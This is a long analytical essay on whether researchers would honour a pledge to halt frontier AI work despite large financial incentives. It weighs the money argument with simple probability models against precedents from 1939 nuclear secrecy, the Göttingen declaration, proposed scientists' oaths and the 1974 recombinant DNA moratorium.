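# Would scientists keep a pledge to stop AI research when breaking it pays?

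## The argument that money would defeat a pledge

A research pledge is a public promise by scientists, or by the organisations that employ them, not to do a stated kind of work. It has no legal force of its own. The best-known example dates from July 1974, when a group of biologists around Paul Berg of Stanford University published a letter asking their colleagues to suspend research with recombinant DNA until an international conference had assessed the hazards. Recombinant DNA is made by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, scientists universally observed the moratorium.

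People who fear that advanced AI could be catastrophic have asked whether AI researchers might do the same. Usually they have in mind a stop to work on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time, which a few companies build at very high cost. The common objection is about money. Gene splicing in 1974 was university science with almost nothing to sell, whereas companies now pay very large sums for advances in AI, and so AI scientists would not keep their word. Written out as premises, the argument runs:

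1. Advances in AI pay the people who make them far more than earlier restrained research would have paid.
2. People break promises when the gain from breaking them is large enough.
3. A few breaches are enough to defeat the pledge.
4. So a pledge to stop AI research would fail.

Premise 1 compares AI with other fields, while premise 2 concerns a threshold, so premise 1 doesn't establish that AI pays enough to meet it. Gene splicing might have paid so little in 1974 that AI could pay a hundred times more and most promises would still hold. Anyone who makes the argument therefore has to show that AI pays enough to make scientists break a pledge, not just more than biology did. The argument needs the comparison because the 1974 moratorium would otherwise be a plain counterexample.

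Money is also only part of the temptation. Forbidden work can bring pay and shares, market position for a company, and scientific credit. Hagendorff (2019), in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, gives the reputation that researchers gain from publishing striking results as a reason they publish risky ones. Access to data and computers that only companies have might also tempt a researcher who would turn down the money. Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021), in *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, tracked academics who moved to companies, but without salary data they could not separate the pull of these resources from the pull of pay.

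### Oaths, company pledges and calls for a halt

An oath is a pledge that an individual makes personally, usually as a matter of professional ethics. The person who takes it often works for an employer who has promised nothing, and can be punished for keeping it. In December 2020 Google dismissed Timnit Gebru, who co-led an ethics team in its AI research unit, after a dispute with senior managers over a paper on the limits and risks of large language models. Jurowetzki and colleagues see the case as a sign of a wider risk that corporate laboratories may discourage research that does not suit their commercial interests. Gebru had not sworn to stop any research, and an employee who refused to work on the company's main product would antagonize the same employer much more.

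When a company makes the pledge, its directors weigh market share and investors' money against its reputation, and they decide for staff who may have promised nothing themselves. A conditional pledge, which takes effect only once enough competitors have made the same promise, reduces what the company loses by stopping, since its rivals stop too. It does less to remove the temptation to cheat afterwards, because a company that keeps working after all its rivals have stopped may gain more than it would have in an open race.

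A call for a halt is a statement that others, or everyone, should stop. Its signers need not promise anything about their own work, so nobody can breach it. The 2023 open letter that asked AI laboratories to pause for six months was such a call. Laboratories carried on, which is evidence that the letter did little to persuade them, but almost no evidence about whether researchers who had promised to stop would have kept their word. People who cite the letter as a broken pledge are therefore using the wrong kind of case.

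### Who has made the argument

Bill Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, gave an early and influential version of premise 1. Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, worried about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, which he expected to produce machines as capable as people by about 2030. Governments had developed twentieth-century nuclear, biological and chemical weapons in their own laboratories, mostly for military use. The newer technologies had obvious commercial uses, and he wrote that they were being developed "almost exclusively by corporate enterprises". He thought the people developing them were driven by financial rewards and global competition, whereas the Manhattan Project physicists had been working during a war.

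Joy still argued for restraint. He proposed "relinquishment", a decision to stop developing the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain knowledge. His model was the United States' unilateral abandonment of biological weapons, which treaties later extended to other countries. He conceded that compliance would be harder to check for technologies without a clear line between commercial and military use, and he wanted scientists to adopt a code like the Hippocratic oath and to report violations even at great personal sacrifice. His precedent has a weakness that he partly admits. Nobody stood to make a fortune from biological weapons, so the American decision shows that a government can give up a military advantage, but not that anyone would give up large profits.

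Berg came to think that timing mattered. In a 2008 essay for *Nature*, quoted by Jurowetzki and colleagues, he advised scientists at publicly funded institutions to work out with the public, as early as possible, how to regulate a new technology. Once "scientists from corporations begin to dominate the research enterprise", he wrote, "it will simply be too late". AI probably passed that point some time ago. At NeurIPS, the main annual AI conference, Google accounted for 167 of the papers accepted in 2019 and Stanford, which came second, for 82, with credit for joint papers divided among institutions. But Berg was writing about who gets to shape the rules. He did not say that corporate scientists would promise to stop and then break the promise, and they might decline to promise at all.

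The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the largest estimate, putting the economic value of human-level AI in the thousands of trillions of dollars in *Human Compatible* (2019). He expected the resulting momentum in companies and governments to overwhelm philosophers' objections. He also doubted that anyone could enforce a ban, because progress towards general-purpose AI happens largely on whiteboards and nobody knows in advance which equations to forbid. His estimate is of the value to the whole world, but premise 2 depends on how much one researcher or company could keep, which is much less.

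Josh Thorsteinson, who has studied the 1974 moratorium, set out the contrast with AI most compactly, in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum. He gives five differences:

- Molecular biologists were few and mostly in the United States, while AI researchers are numerous and spread across the world.
- The moratorium worked in the West but did not stop gene splicing in the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme.
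- It lasted only months, and the scientists expected to resume their work afterwards. A useful AI pause would be much longer and would probably have no set end.
- The call for a six-month AI pause in 2023 had no effect.
- The incentives to build transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society on a very large scale, are far greater than the incentives were for recombinant DNA.

Only the last of these is about the payoff. If Thorsteinson is right about the other four, an AI pledge might fail even if AI researchers earned what biologists earned in 1974. Its failure would then be weak evidence that money was the cause. His second point also fits poorly with the claim that observance was universal.

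*Against an AI Research Moratorium*, an online essay opposing the six-month proposal, makes the argument in terms of power. Each group competing to build AI can join a moratorium, openly refuse, or claim to join and carry on in secret, which the essay calls stealth defection. Honest members lose ground to the secret defectors. If the essay is right, a pledge would do harm as well as fail, because it would lead to a covert arms race that the most secretive and paranoid groups would win, and the public would no longer know what was happening in the laboratories.

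### Valuable technologies that people left alone

The main objection to this argument is that people forgo lucrative technologies more often than it allows. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, says that someone who fears a machine that could destroy humanity can try to build a better one first or try to prevent anyone from building one, and that the second option deserves at least serious thought. Andy Matuschak, in notes on the piece, highlights her point that AI researchers are willing to attempt something close to building a god but give up on coordinating people because it seems hard. Grace also points to technologies of great economic value, including medical research, that have moved more slowly than they could have for the sake of safety.

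In its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, Grace's research group, AI Impacts, looks for cases in which an actor could have expected substantial value from a technology but held back because it would have harmed others. The group's larger list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, includes geoengineering, or deliberate intervention in the climate, among the cases investigated. Its estimated value is $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century.

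Geoengineering is a weaker example than its size suggests, though, because the benefits of a cooler planet would go to billions of people and no engineer or company could have kept more than a sliver of them. An AI company, by contrast, can sell access to its model. Geoengineering therefore shows that a large benefit to the world does not guarantee that anyone will pursue a technology, which counts against a careless use of Russell's figure, but it is much weaker evidence of how a researcher would respond to a job offer. Nuclear power is a closer comparison, since utilities could have sold the electricity. A commenter on *muddling along is more likely than dystopia* replies that a company can train and release an AI system within a year and perhaps recover its costs a few years later, so the gains from AI are easier to realise than those from nuclear power, and policymakers will find it harder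 to support strict rules. Like many of the cases of restraint, that comparison concerns regulation, which a voluntary pledge has to work without.

### When breaking the pledge pays

A simple rule makes the disagreement about premise 2 more exact. Let W be what a researcher gains by doing the forbidden work, m the moral cost of breaking the promise expressed in money, p the chance of detection, and L the penalty that follows detection. The researcher breaks the pledge when

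W > m + p × L.

Economists have long described crime in much the same way. In an invented example where m is $500,000, p is 0.5 and L is $1 million, the right-hand side is $500,000 plus half of $1 million, or $1 million. If two researchers have the same conscience and run the same risk, one who stands to gain $50,000 keeps the pledge and one who stands to gain $2 million breaks it.

With these numbers, even certain detection would raise the threshold only to $1.5 million, so a researcher who stood to gain $2 million would still break the pledge. With a 50% chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed $3 million, or the moral cost $1.5 million, to stop that researcher. No court enforces a pledge, so the penalty, L, consists mostly of lost reputation and lost jobs, and an employer who wants the forbidden work done can make up for much of both.

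W is the difference between what the forbidden work pays and what the same person would earn while keeping the pledge, so salary alone is only a rough guide to the temptation to break it. A highly paid AI researcher gives up little by stopping if permitted work, such as research on the safety of existing models, pays nearly as much, but someone whose shares would collapse if the company stopped would lose a great deal.

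People differ most in the moral cost, m. Some would refuse to do certain things however large W was. A researcher who thinks the forbidden work might kill everyone, including their own family, will also set m far higher than they would for a breach of laboratory etiquette. Others think the danger is imaginary and signed because their colleagues did, so their m may be close to zero. The example uses a single m for the whole profession only for simplicity.

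### Many people, each with a small chance of breaking

Suppose each of n people has the same chance q of breaking the pledge, and each decides independently. The chance that at least one of them breaks it is

1 − (1 − q)^n.

With q at 1%, the chance of at least one breach is 26% for 30 people, 63% for 100 and more than 99.9% for 1,000. For 1,000 people to have a 90% chance of no breach, q would have to be about 1 in 9,500. Thorsteinson's point about the size of the field counts against a pledge here, because Jurowetzki and colleagues found about 294,000 authors with more than one AI paper between 2000 and 2020. Hagendorff takes as a fundamental premise that companies, agencies and universities will always contain some people with malign motives who exploit whatever is technically possible, which would mean that q never reaches zero.

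Assuming independence exaggerates the danger, at least for a given average q. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that a profession's shared norm holds completely nine times in ten and otherwise collapses, leaving each member with a 10% chance of breaking the pledge. The average chance per person is still 1%, but the chance of any breach among 1,000 people is about 10%, not the near certainty the formula gave. Scientists are plainly not independent, because they know each other, review each other's papers and depend on each other's good opinion. If the norm does collapse, this closeness makes matters worse, because everyone sees colleagues breaking the pledge and many breaches come at once.

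Breaches can also happen without greed. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a group in which each person can take an action alone. All of them want the best for everyone, and each forms an honest but imperfect estimate of whether the action would do good. The action happens if even one estimate is positive, so the most optimistic person decides, and in a large group that person is likely to be mistaken. Suppose errors follow a bell curve and the action does harm equal to the typical error (one standard deviation). One person alone would wrongly judge it beneficial about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person does so is 58% among five independent judges and 82% among ten.

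A bigger penalty, the remedy for greed, does little to deter someone who sincerely believes that one more experiment will save lives. Bostrom and his co-authors recommend that people in this position give weight to what the others think before acting alone, either by pooling their judgements or by deferring to the group. Money makes the curse worse if it pushes everyone's estimates upwards, and a researcher with valuable shares in an AI company has a financial reason to find the optimistic case convincing.

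### What a breach of an AI pledge would take

All these calculations treat the first breach as the end of the pledge. That is right for some research. A single laboratory can defeat a pledge not to edit embryos, for example, by editing one. Joy thought all the technologies he feared would be like this, because they would need no large facilities or rare materials, and "knowledge alone" would be enough.

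But frontier AI has turned out to need many specialised chips, a lot of capital and a large team. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), a paper on AI systems that do research by themselves, argues that algorithms and data are easy to copy, but that these systems also need substantial computing resources, which give regulators a natural point of enforcement. Those resources are also a natural point for enforcing a pledge. Most of those 294,000 authors could break a promise not to build a frontier model only by going to work for a company that was building one.

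Several people who replied to *Against an AI Research Moratorium* argued that it would be hard to defect in secret. Chips can be traced from the factories that make them, they said, so a large computing cluster is hard to hide. The published list of contributors to GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, runs over several pages, and any of them could talk. A company also can't ask candidates whether they would keep an illegitimate project quiet without revealing that it exists. The formula for n people now works in favour of the pledge. If a secret project needs 200 staff and each has a 1% chance of exposing it, the chance that somebody does is 87%. One replier offered Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests as a counterexample, but was unsure how many employees had known about it.

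However, detection matters only if a breach has consequences. A company may break its pledge openly, announce that circumstances have changed, and dare its critics to respond. Having only a few capable companies doesn't guarantee safety either, because each faces a far larger W than any employee does. If five companies could build the next model and each independently had a 20% chance of breaking a common pledge, the chance of at least one breach would be 67%. The need for chips and capital makes secret breaches much less likely, but a company would be about as tempted as before to breach openly.

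How much harm a breach does depends on what the pledge was for. One reply to the essay considers a case in which the three leading laboratories stop and the fourth continues in secret. The dangerous system is then delayed by the leaders' head start plus any time the fourth laboratory loses to secrecy. The pledge has failed if it was meant to prevent the system for ever, but it may have partly succeeded if it was meant to gain two years for safety research. A pledge also gives less protection over time, as more people become able to break it. Hagendorff describes a process of "deskilling", in which ready-made software and manuals reduce the knowledge that people need to use a method. The cost of the computing needed for a given level of ability also tends to fall as chips and techniques improve. Hundreds of groups may eventually be able to break a pledge that only a few companies could break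 this year.

### "Someone else will do it"

A researcher tempted to break a pledge can use the excuse that the work will go ahead anyway. This excuse depends on a factual claim about replacement, that other people will be hired to do the work that abstaining researchers refuse. In the decision rule, the excuse affects m, because breaking a promise feels less serious to someone who believes that keeping it would change nothing.

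One reply to *Against an AI Research Moratorium* compares AI research to pushing a bus full of children, your own among them, towards a precipice while somebody pays you for each step. It would make no sense to keep pushing for fear that others will earn the money instead, since their children are on the bus too. On this view, game theory is irrelevant, and people keep pushing only because they have not understood where the bus is going.

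Another commenter added complications to the scenario. Fog hides the precipice, so you think it is probably there but can't be sure. Twenty other people are pushing, and each earns $10,000 per centimetre. Most of them seem to believe the ground is level, and any one of them could keep the bus moving alone. Anyone can also pretend to have stopped. In this version, your stopping may not save anyone, even if you understand the danger perfectly.

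I think the second picture is closer to the position of AI researchers, but even there the excuse is weaker than it sounds. The same commenter allows that if twenty people stop and one continues, the bus still goes over, "just a bit later", and a delay helps if anyone is using the time to build a barrier. Someone who stops, giving up $10,000 per centimetre, also tells the others something about the fog that no speech could, and the commenters who disagreed about the bus nearly agreed on this. Companies can rarely replace people perfectly, either. One that loses its best people to a pledge may hire others, but it has to find them, pay them and wait while they learn. Anyone who uses the excuse is assuming that companies manage this well, which is a factual question about the labour market.

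### Choosing cases that test the argument

The pledges that scientists have kept are an imperfect test, because they differ from a pledge on AI in several ways at once, as Thorsteinson's list suggests. One difference is length, since a scientist who expects to resume work in a few months gives up little by waiting. Another is scope. Guttinger (2017), in *Trust in Science*, points out that the restraint biologists proposed in 2015 on editing human embryos was partial and temporary: it covered only clinical use and invited the research that might later justify lifting it. Researchers could honour it and still publish. A halt to frontier AI would forbid the central work of the companies concerned, perhaps with no end date.

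Fields also differ in the size of their communities and the laws that apply to them. Where a statute or a funding agency's rules already forbid an experiment, scientists who refrain from it may be obeying those rules rather than keeping a promise. If a field combines low payoffs with a short, narrow pledge, a small membership and legal backing, there is no way to tell which of these led its members to keep their word.

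Fields in which the money arrived after the pledge are more informative. The science and many of the people stay the same while W rises, so a change in behaviour is easier to trace to the payoff. If researchers kept to their restrictions only until companies made them offers, the argument from money gains support. If they kept to them while colleagues grew rich, premise 2 needs a higher threshold than its supporters assume. The comparison is imperfect because fears can fade and laws can appear over the same years. Gene splicing is the first case to examine. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* recounts that Stanford University filed for a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974, while the moratorium was still in force, and that the company Genentech was founded in 1976.

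## Physicists' pledges and proposed oaths for scientists, 1939 to 1999

Physicists tried to restrain dangerous research by agreement 35 years before the biologists did. In January 1939 they learned that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist then in New York, saw that if each split released more than one neutron, those neutrons could split more nuclei in a chain reaction, which might make a bomb possible. He feared that Germany would build one first, and he began asking colleagues not to publish their results.

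Szilard asked for secrecy, which is a smaller sacrifice for a scientist than stopping research. A physicist who agreed gave up publication, at least for a time, but could carry on with the experiments and show the results to trusted laboratories.

### Szilard's attempt at secrecy in 1939

The historian Spencer Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), reconstructed the episode from the participants' papers and interviews. Szilard first took the idea to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who replied "Nuts!" Fermi thought a chain reaction unlikely and regarded publication as part of scientific morality. On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, who had shared a Nobel Prize for making elements artificially radioactive. He told Joliot only that a cable might follow if the Americans agreed on any restrictions. No cable had come by March, when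 Joliot and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

Szilard first made a proper proposal on 31 March, in a telegram that his friend Victor Weisskopf signed. Physicists would still submit papers to journals, so that the submission date would prove who had been first, but the editors would delay printing them. Manuscripts would circulate among cooperating laboratories in the United States, England, France and Denmark. By then Fermi had agreed to go along with the majority, and the Columbia group had asked the *Physical Review* to hold its papers. Two prominent British physicists promised support, a rival group in Washington promised to withhold future papers, and Niels Bohr joined in although he doubted that the work would stay secret. The pledge was conditional, and the French were the main group that had not joined.

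Joliot cabled back in early April: "QUESTION STUDIED MY OPINION IS TO PUBLISH NOW". On 22 April, *Nature* published his group's next paper, which estimated that each fission released between three and four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). The Columbia physicists gave up withholding their own papers and had them printed. According to Weart, the French figures prompted physicists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, and both countries then began official research on nuclear energy.

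Joliot had never joined Szilard's "self-censorship ring", although Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, writes on his blog, Restricted Data, that the French team had broken it. Those who had promised to hold back did so until it was clear the French would not, so the episode shows a conditional pledge failing to take effect rather than scientists breaking their word.

### Why Joliot's group published

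Scientific credit was a large part of it, because if the French held back and others didn't, the others would eclipse them. Joliot had particular reason to care about being first. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Spencer Weart’s Interview* (2018), Weart recalls that Joliot and Curie had narrowly missed discovering both the neutron and the positron, and that when they found artificial radioactivity, Joliot danced around the room because this time they were not too late.

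The French also doubted that everyone would comply. As far as they knew, the plan came from two Central European refugees on the edge of the Columbia group, and they might have taken it more seriously if it had come from Fermi or Bohr. An American press report had also wrongly claimed that physicists in Washington had already announced the same discovery. Smyth's official American account of 1945, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, attributes Joliot's refusal to a different publication, a letter that had reached the *Physical Review* before all the Americans had agreed to the plan. In both accounts, Joliot thought that others were already publishing.

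He and his colleagues also saw little danger. Physicists then thought a bomb would need tons of natural uranium, and the French expected power stations to come long before weapons. In the decision rule's terms, they put the moral cost of publishing close to zero because they had made no promise and did not expect to hurt anyone.

Money was a lesser motive, and Joliot's group wanted it mainly for the next stage of their research. They worried that if others published first, they would struggle to raise funds for developing nuclear power. La Radioactivité's *A nuclear phenomenon that escaped the hands of physicists* recounts that they took out three patents in the first days of May, including one on a device for producing energy. Europhysics News (2009) adds that Joliot then went to Brussels to propose a partnership with the Union minière du Haut-Katanga, which owned the most important uranium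 mines. The patents were in the name of the French state's research fund rather than the physicists. In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014), Wellerstein explains that physicists of that generation used patents to direct commercial profits back into science.

The 1939 failure gives mixed support to the argument about AI. It shows that an agreement among scientists can collapse because one laboratory is unwilling. But the scientists had hardly any personal wealth at stake, so AI's high salaries cannot be the only reason to doubt a pledge.

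### How withholding became general in 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission, but papers continued to appear in the United States. Szilard held back a long paper on nuclear reactor design that he had finished in February 1940. He wrote to the US government's uranium committee that physicists without an established name should not have to give up publication for nothing, and that a special fund might supplement their university salaries. The committee did nothing about secrecy, and an admiral who attended one of its meetings suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

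They began to do so case by case. Fermi had just measured carbon's absorption of neutrons and found it low enough for carbon to be used in a reactor. He lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the measurement secret, but the Columbia physicist George Pegram persuaded him to do so. Weart thinks the secrecy may have mattered a great deal, because German physicists later mismeasured carbon's absorption, abandoned carbon, and spent the war trying to obtain enough of a much rarer material. In May, Louis Turner of Princeton agreed to delay a paper predicting that a reactor could produce a new fissionable element, later named plutonium. Turner had not realised that he was describing the easiest route to a bomb.

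Then on 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter from two Berkeley physicists, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, reporting the first step of the process Turner had predicted. They had not seen the connection with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested, which helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin to establish a general system in which editors sent him doubtful papers, he circulated them to a small committee of physicists, and the committee told the editors whether to print. No law required editors or physicists to take part. Smyth, who had every reason to be generous in an official history, congratulated the country's scientists on "their complete cooperation", but nothing in Weart's account contradicts him.

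Several things had changed since Joliot's refusal. Germany was overrunning France, which made the danger vivid. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed any such procedure six months earlier. The request now came from a committee of respected American physicists rather than from two refugees by telegram. Because papers went through a few journals, the committee could see whether physicists were complying. To protect the physicists' credit for their work, Breit promised that the withheld papers would eventually appear with their original dates and an acknowledgement of their authors' public spirit.

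He was largely right about that. APS News (2024) describes a list of 18 letters and articles that the editor of the *Physical Review* proposed to release. Two of them were papers on plutonium by Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues, the first of which had reached the journal in January 1941. Both papers appeared in 1946, and Seaborg and McMillan shared a Nobel Prize in 1951. The physicists in the scheme had only postponed their reward, and they had continued their research, much of which soon went into building the bomb.

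### A pledge that Bohr probably never made

Dobrev (2018) argues in *AI Should Not Be an Open Source Project* that an agreement among AI researchers not to make their discovery would not hold. As a parallel, he reports that Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist in Germany's wartime uranium programme, said he and Bohr had pledged at a secret meeting in 1941 not to build an atomic bomb. Dobrev adds that Bohr denied this, but cites no source for either statement.

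Bohr and Heisenberg met in German-occupied Copenhagen in September 1941, but neither man's best-known account of the meeting mentions a pledge. Heisenberg wrote in the 1950s that he had tried to raise the question of whether physicists should work on the bomb, and that Bohr was too shocked to take it up. In draft letters that his family released in 2002, Bohr recalled that Heisenberg had given him the impression that Germany was working on atomic weapons under Heisenberg's leadership. From late 1943, Bohr advised the bomb's designers at Los Alamos, the Manhattan Project's weapons laboratory. The story is not evidence that physicists break promises, because there was probably no promise. Bohr did agree to the delay in publishing in 1939.

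### Joseph Rotblat leaves the Manhattan Project

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had joined the work because he feared a German bomb, came to Los Alamos with the British team in early 1944. Late that year he learned that Germany had abandoned its attempt, and he asked to leave. Security officers accused him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union, and he could leave only after agreeing not to tell his colleagues why. He sailed for Britain in December.

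Historians usually describe Joseph Rotblat as the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on grounds of conscience before the bombing of Hiroshima. In a 1985 essay, he gave several reasons why the others stayed, but did not mention high pay. The most common reason, he wrote, was scientific curiosity, since people wanted to know whether their calculations were right. Some believed that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed with Rotblat but feared that leaving would damage their careers.

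Rotblat's account is one man's recollection after forty years. Nobody at Los Alamos had sworn to stop if the German threat disappeared, so those who stayed broke no promise. But almost everyone kept working after the original justification had gone, which bears on how much a future pledge could rely on conscience alone. Rotblat's silence made this more likely, because colleagues who did not know his reasons could not be persuaded by them. By contrast, some people who resigned from AI companies have publicly explained why. Rotblat's departure did not visibly affect the project, which tested a bomb seven months later.

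### The Göttingen declaration of 1957

The closest precedent for a personal oath to abstain came from West Germany in April 1957, when the government was planning to equip its new army, the Bundeswehr, with tactical atomic weapons. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer had publicly compared these weapons to improved artillery. Eighteen nuclear scientists replied in a statement, which the University of Göttingen has published in English as *The Manifesto*. They wrote that a single tactical weapon would have an effect like that of the Hiroshima bomb. They asked West Germany to do without nuclear weapons of every kind, and said that none of them would be willing to take part in making, testing or using any.

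The signers included Heisenberg, Max Born and Otto Hahn, one of the discoverers of fission. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker was the main author. Several had worked in Germany's wartime uranium programme, so they could plausibly have been asked to do the work they were refusing. Lorenz, in a dissertation on the eighteen, writes that they acted together for different reasons, and calls them "a blocked elite", without representation in the government. Some may have wanted influence as well as a clear conscience.

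As far as is known, all eighteen signers kept the pledge. It was easy to keep because they never had to turn down a real offer to work on nuclear weapons. In 1954, as part of the agreements that brought West Germany into NATO, Adenauer had already promised not to manufacture atomic weapons on the country's territory. No West German laboratory was hiring people to build them, and no company could have sold them. The closest thing to a temptation came later in 1957, when the French, Italian and West German defence ministers began secret talks on producing nuclear weapons together, but Charles de Gaulle ended West Germany's part in the plan in 1958.

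The signers also gave up very little of their field. In the same paragraph in which they refused weapons work, they stressed the importance of peaceful nuclear energy and said they wanted to continue working on it. West Germany had set up a ministry for atomic affairs in 1955 and was building a reactor centre at Karlsruhe, where one of the eighteen, Karl Wirtz, went on to direct an institute. In the decision rule, W was close to zero, because permitted work was more plentiful than forbidden work and paid at least as well. An AI researcher in a similar position would refuse military contracts but continue to build new models. A pledge to stop building frontier models would be more like nuclear physicists giving up reactors as well as weapons.

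The political half of the declaration was less successful. In 1958 the West German parliament voted to let the Bundeswehr have nuclear-capable weapons, with the warheads remaining in American custody. The government did not need the eighteen physicists' help because the American weapons already existed.

### A Hippocratic oath for scientists

The Göttingen signers refused a specific kind of work, but most later proposals were for general oaths modelled on the Hippocratic oath. In a 1968 lecture in Vienna, the philosopher Karl Popper proposed that science students pledge to advance knowledge, respect their teachers and hold an overriding loyalty to humanity. Rotblat raised the idea of an oath again when he accepted the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. In *Science* in 1999, he endorsed a pledge by the Student Pugwash Group, an offshoot of the peace conferences he had helped to found. People who take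 it promise to consider the ethical implications of their work and not to use their education "for any purpose intended to harm human beings or the environment".

This oath rules out only "intended" harm, and hardly any AI researcher intends to harm anyone. Someone who took it could therefore join a frontier laboratory without breaking it, even if the work turned out to be catastrophic. Popper's loyalty to humanity is broader but no more definite, since a researcher who expects AI to cure diseases may think that loyalty requires building it faster. Nobody can tell whether a person has kept an oath unless it names the forbidden work.

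The American Association for the Advancement of Science counted sixteen oaths proposed for scientists or engineers during the twentieth century, most of them after 1970. At a meeting it held on the subject in 2000, critics said that an oath would make scientists look good without changing what they did, and that opponents of a field such as stem-cell research could use one to shut it down. They also said that some scientists would refuse on principle to swear anything, and that the profession would never agree on the wording. Others objected that creating knowledge is separate from deciding how to use it. The participants broadly agreed to tolerate people drafting oaths, but thought that an oath carried serious risks for science.

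In 2001, the biologist John Sulston wanted an oath partly to protect scientists from employers who might prefer them to be less than truthful. A researcher who can cite a professional duty has a better answer to a manager than one who can cite only a personal objection. Licensing bodies can end a doctor's career over misconduct, but most scientists need no licence to work, so the protection would depend on whether colleagues and courts took the oath seriously.

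There is no good evidence that any of these oaths changed what scientists did. Nobody seems to have compared the later choices of people who took one with those of similar people who did not. Even that comparison would be hard to interpret, because students who volunteer for an ethical pledge may already be less willing to take weapons jobs. Experiments that assign promises at random avoid this problem, but they usually involve far less money than an AI company can offer.

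## The gene-splicing moratorium of 1974 and the money that followed

The biologists who called for a pause in 1974 named the experiments they would not do, unlike the drafters of general oaths. Within a few years, some of them had a chance to get rich from gene splicing.

Gene splicing depends on plasmids, small rings of DNA that many bacteria carry and copy when they divide. The enzyme EcoRI cuts DNA at a particular short sequence, leaving ends that stick to any other DNA it has cut. A scientist can cut open a plasmid, let a gene from another organism stick to it, seal the join and put the ring back into a bacterium. The bacterium copies the foreign gene as it multiplies, which biologists call cloning the gene. Some bacteria also make the protein the gene encodes, such as insulin.

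### Janet Mertz drops an experiment, 1971

Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Berg's laboratory at Stanford, gave up a gene-splicing experiment three years before anyone proposed a moratorium. She had planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In June 1971 she described the plan during a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, feared the bacteria might spread a cancer gene among people and urged Berg to stop the work. Mertz told Berg she would not go ahead. Berg saw no real danger at first, but that winter he suspended the whole line of research in his laboratory.

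The historian Doogab Yi, in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, describes how much Mertz gave up. In 1972 she and Ronald Davis, a young Stanford professor, discovered that EcoRI leaves sticky ends, which made splicing far easier. By June she had joined SV40 to a bacterial plasmid. If she had put the joined DNA into bacteria, she might have become the first person to clone a gene. Asked at a meeting that August whether she had tried, she replied that she had sterilised the molecules in an autoclave.

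Stanley Cohen, whose Stanford laboratory was down the hall from Berg's, and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) cloned genes in March 1973. They relied on the sticky ends but used no tumour virus. Later that year John Morrow, another of Berg's students, worked with them to clone frog DNA, and Berg learned of it only afterwards. Cohen and Boyer became the legal inventors of gene cloning, and Mertz left the field. Her restraint probably kept her from making a famous discovery, though Cohen and Boyer did not strictly replace her, because they had not done the experiment she refused to do.

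Her decision to stop is the clearest case of conscience in the history of gene splicing. No rule required her to stop, and no colleagues had promised to stop with her. Her objection was also broader than most of theirs, because she worried about where genetic engineering might lead and thought society should decide whether to use a discovery.

### The experiments that the Berg letter named

When Boyer announced the first cloning results at a conference in June 1973, some of the scientists present were worried enough to write to the National Academy of Sciences, which turned to Berg for advice. By then researchers were telephoning him to ask for materials. He recalled that many of them had in mind "some kind of horror experiment" and had not thought about the risks. His committee met in April 1974, and its letter appeared in *Science* on 26 July. Eleven scientists signed, including Cohen,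 Boyer, David Baltimore, and James Watson, who had helped to discover the structure of DNA. They asked scientists everywhere to join them in deferring two kinds of experiment:

- putting genes for antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins into bacteria that did not already have them;
- joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other DNA that copies itself.

They also warned that nobody should "lightly" join ordinary animal DNA to plasmids, because it might contain sequences like those of tumour viruses. But they did not ask anyone to stop such experiments.

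The halt therefore covered only some gene splicing. The experiments with the most obvious commercial promise, those like Morrow's in which bacteria copied an animal gene, were subject only to the warning. Some scientists probably postponed more work than the signers had asked them to. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), a history of the controversy, describes research around the world as "officially or unofficially put on ice" until the conference.

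The eleven signers of the letter were making a pledge, and several of them had work to lose. Baltimore set aside studies of polio virus that used the new technique. The signers could only ask other scientists to halt, so most scientists who observed the moratorium were following a request from eminent colleagues, not keeping a pledge.

### Asilomar replaces the halt with rules

About 150 people from 16 countries met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. Most were scientists, but the organisers had also invited lawyers and 16 journalists. They agreed to end the moratorium and sort experiments into four levels of risk, with stricter containment at each higher level, but continued to rule out a few of the most dangerous experiments. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) reports that Watson, Cohen and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg voted against the final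 document.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of this research, adopted interim rules almost at once and issued full guidelines on 23 June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of laboratory containment, from P1, which meant ordinary good practice, to P4, which required airlocks and showers on the way out. For riskier experiments, scientists also had to use weakened bacteria. According to the National Library of Medicine, about one in 100 million bacteria of the middle grade of weakened strain would be expected to survive outside the laboratory.

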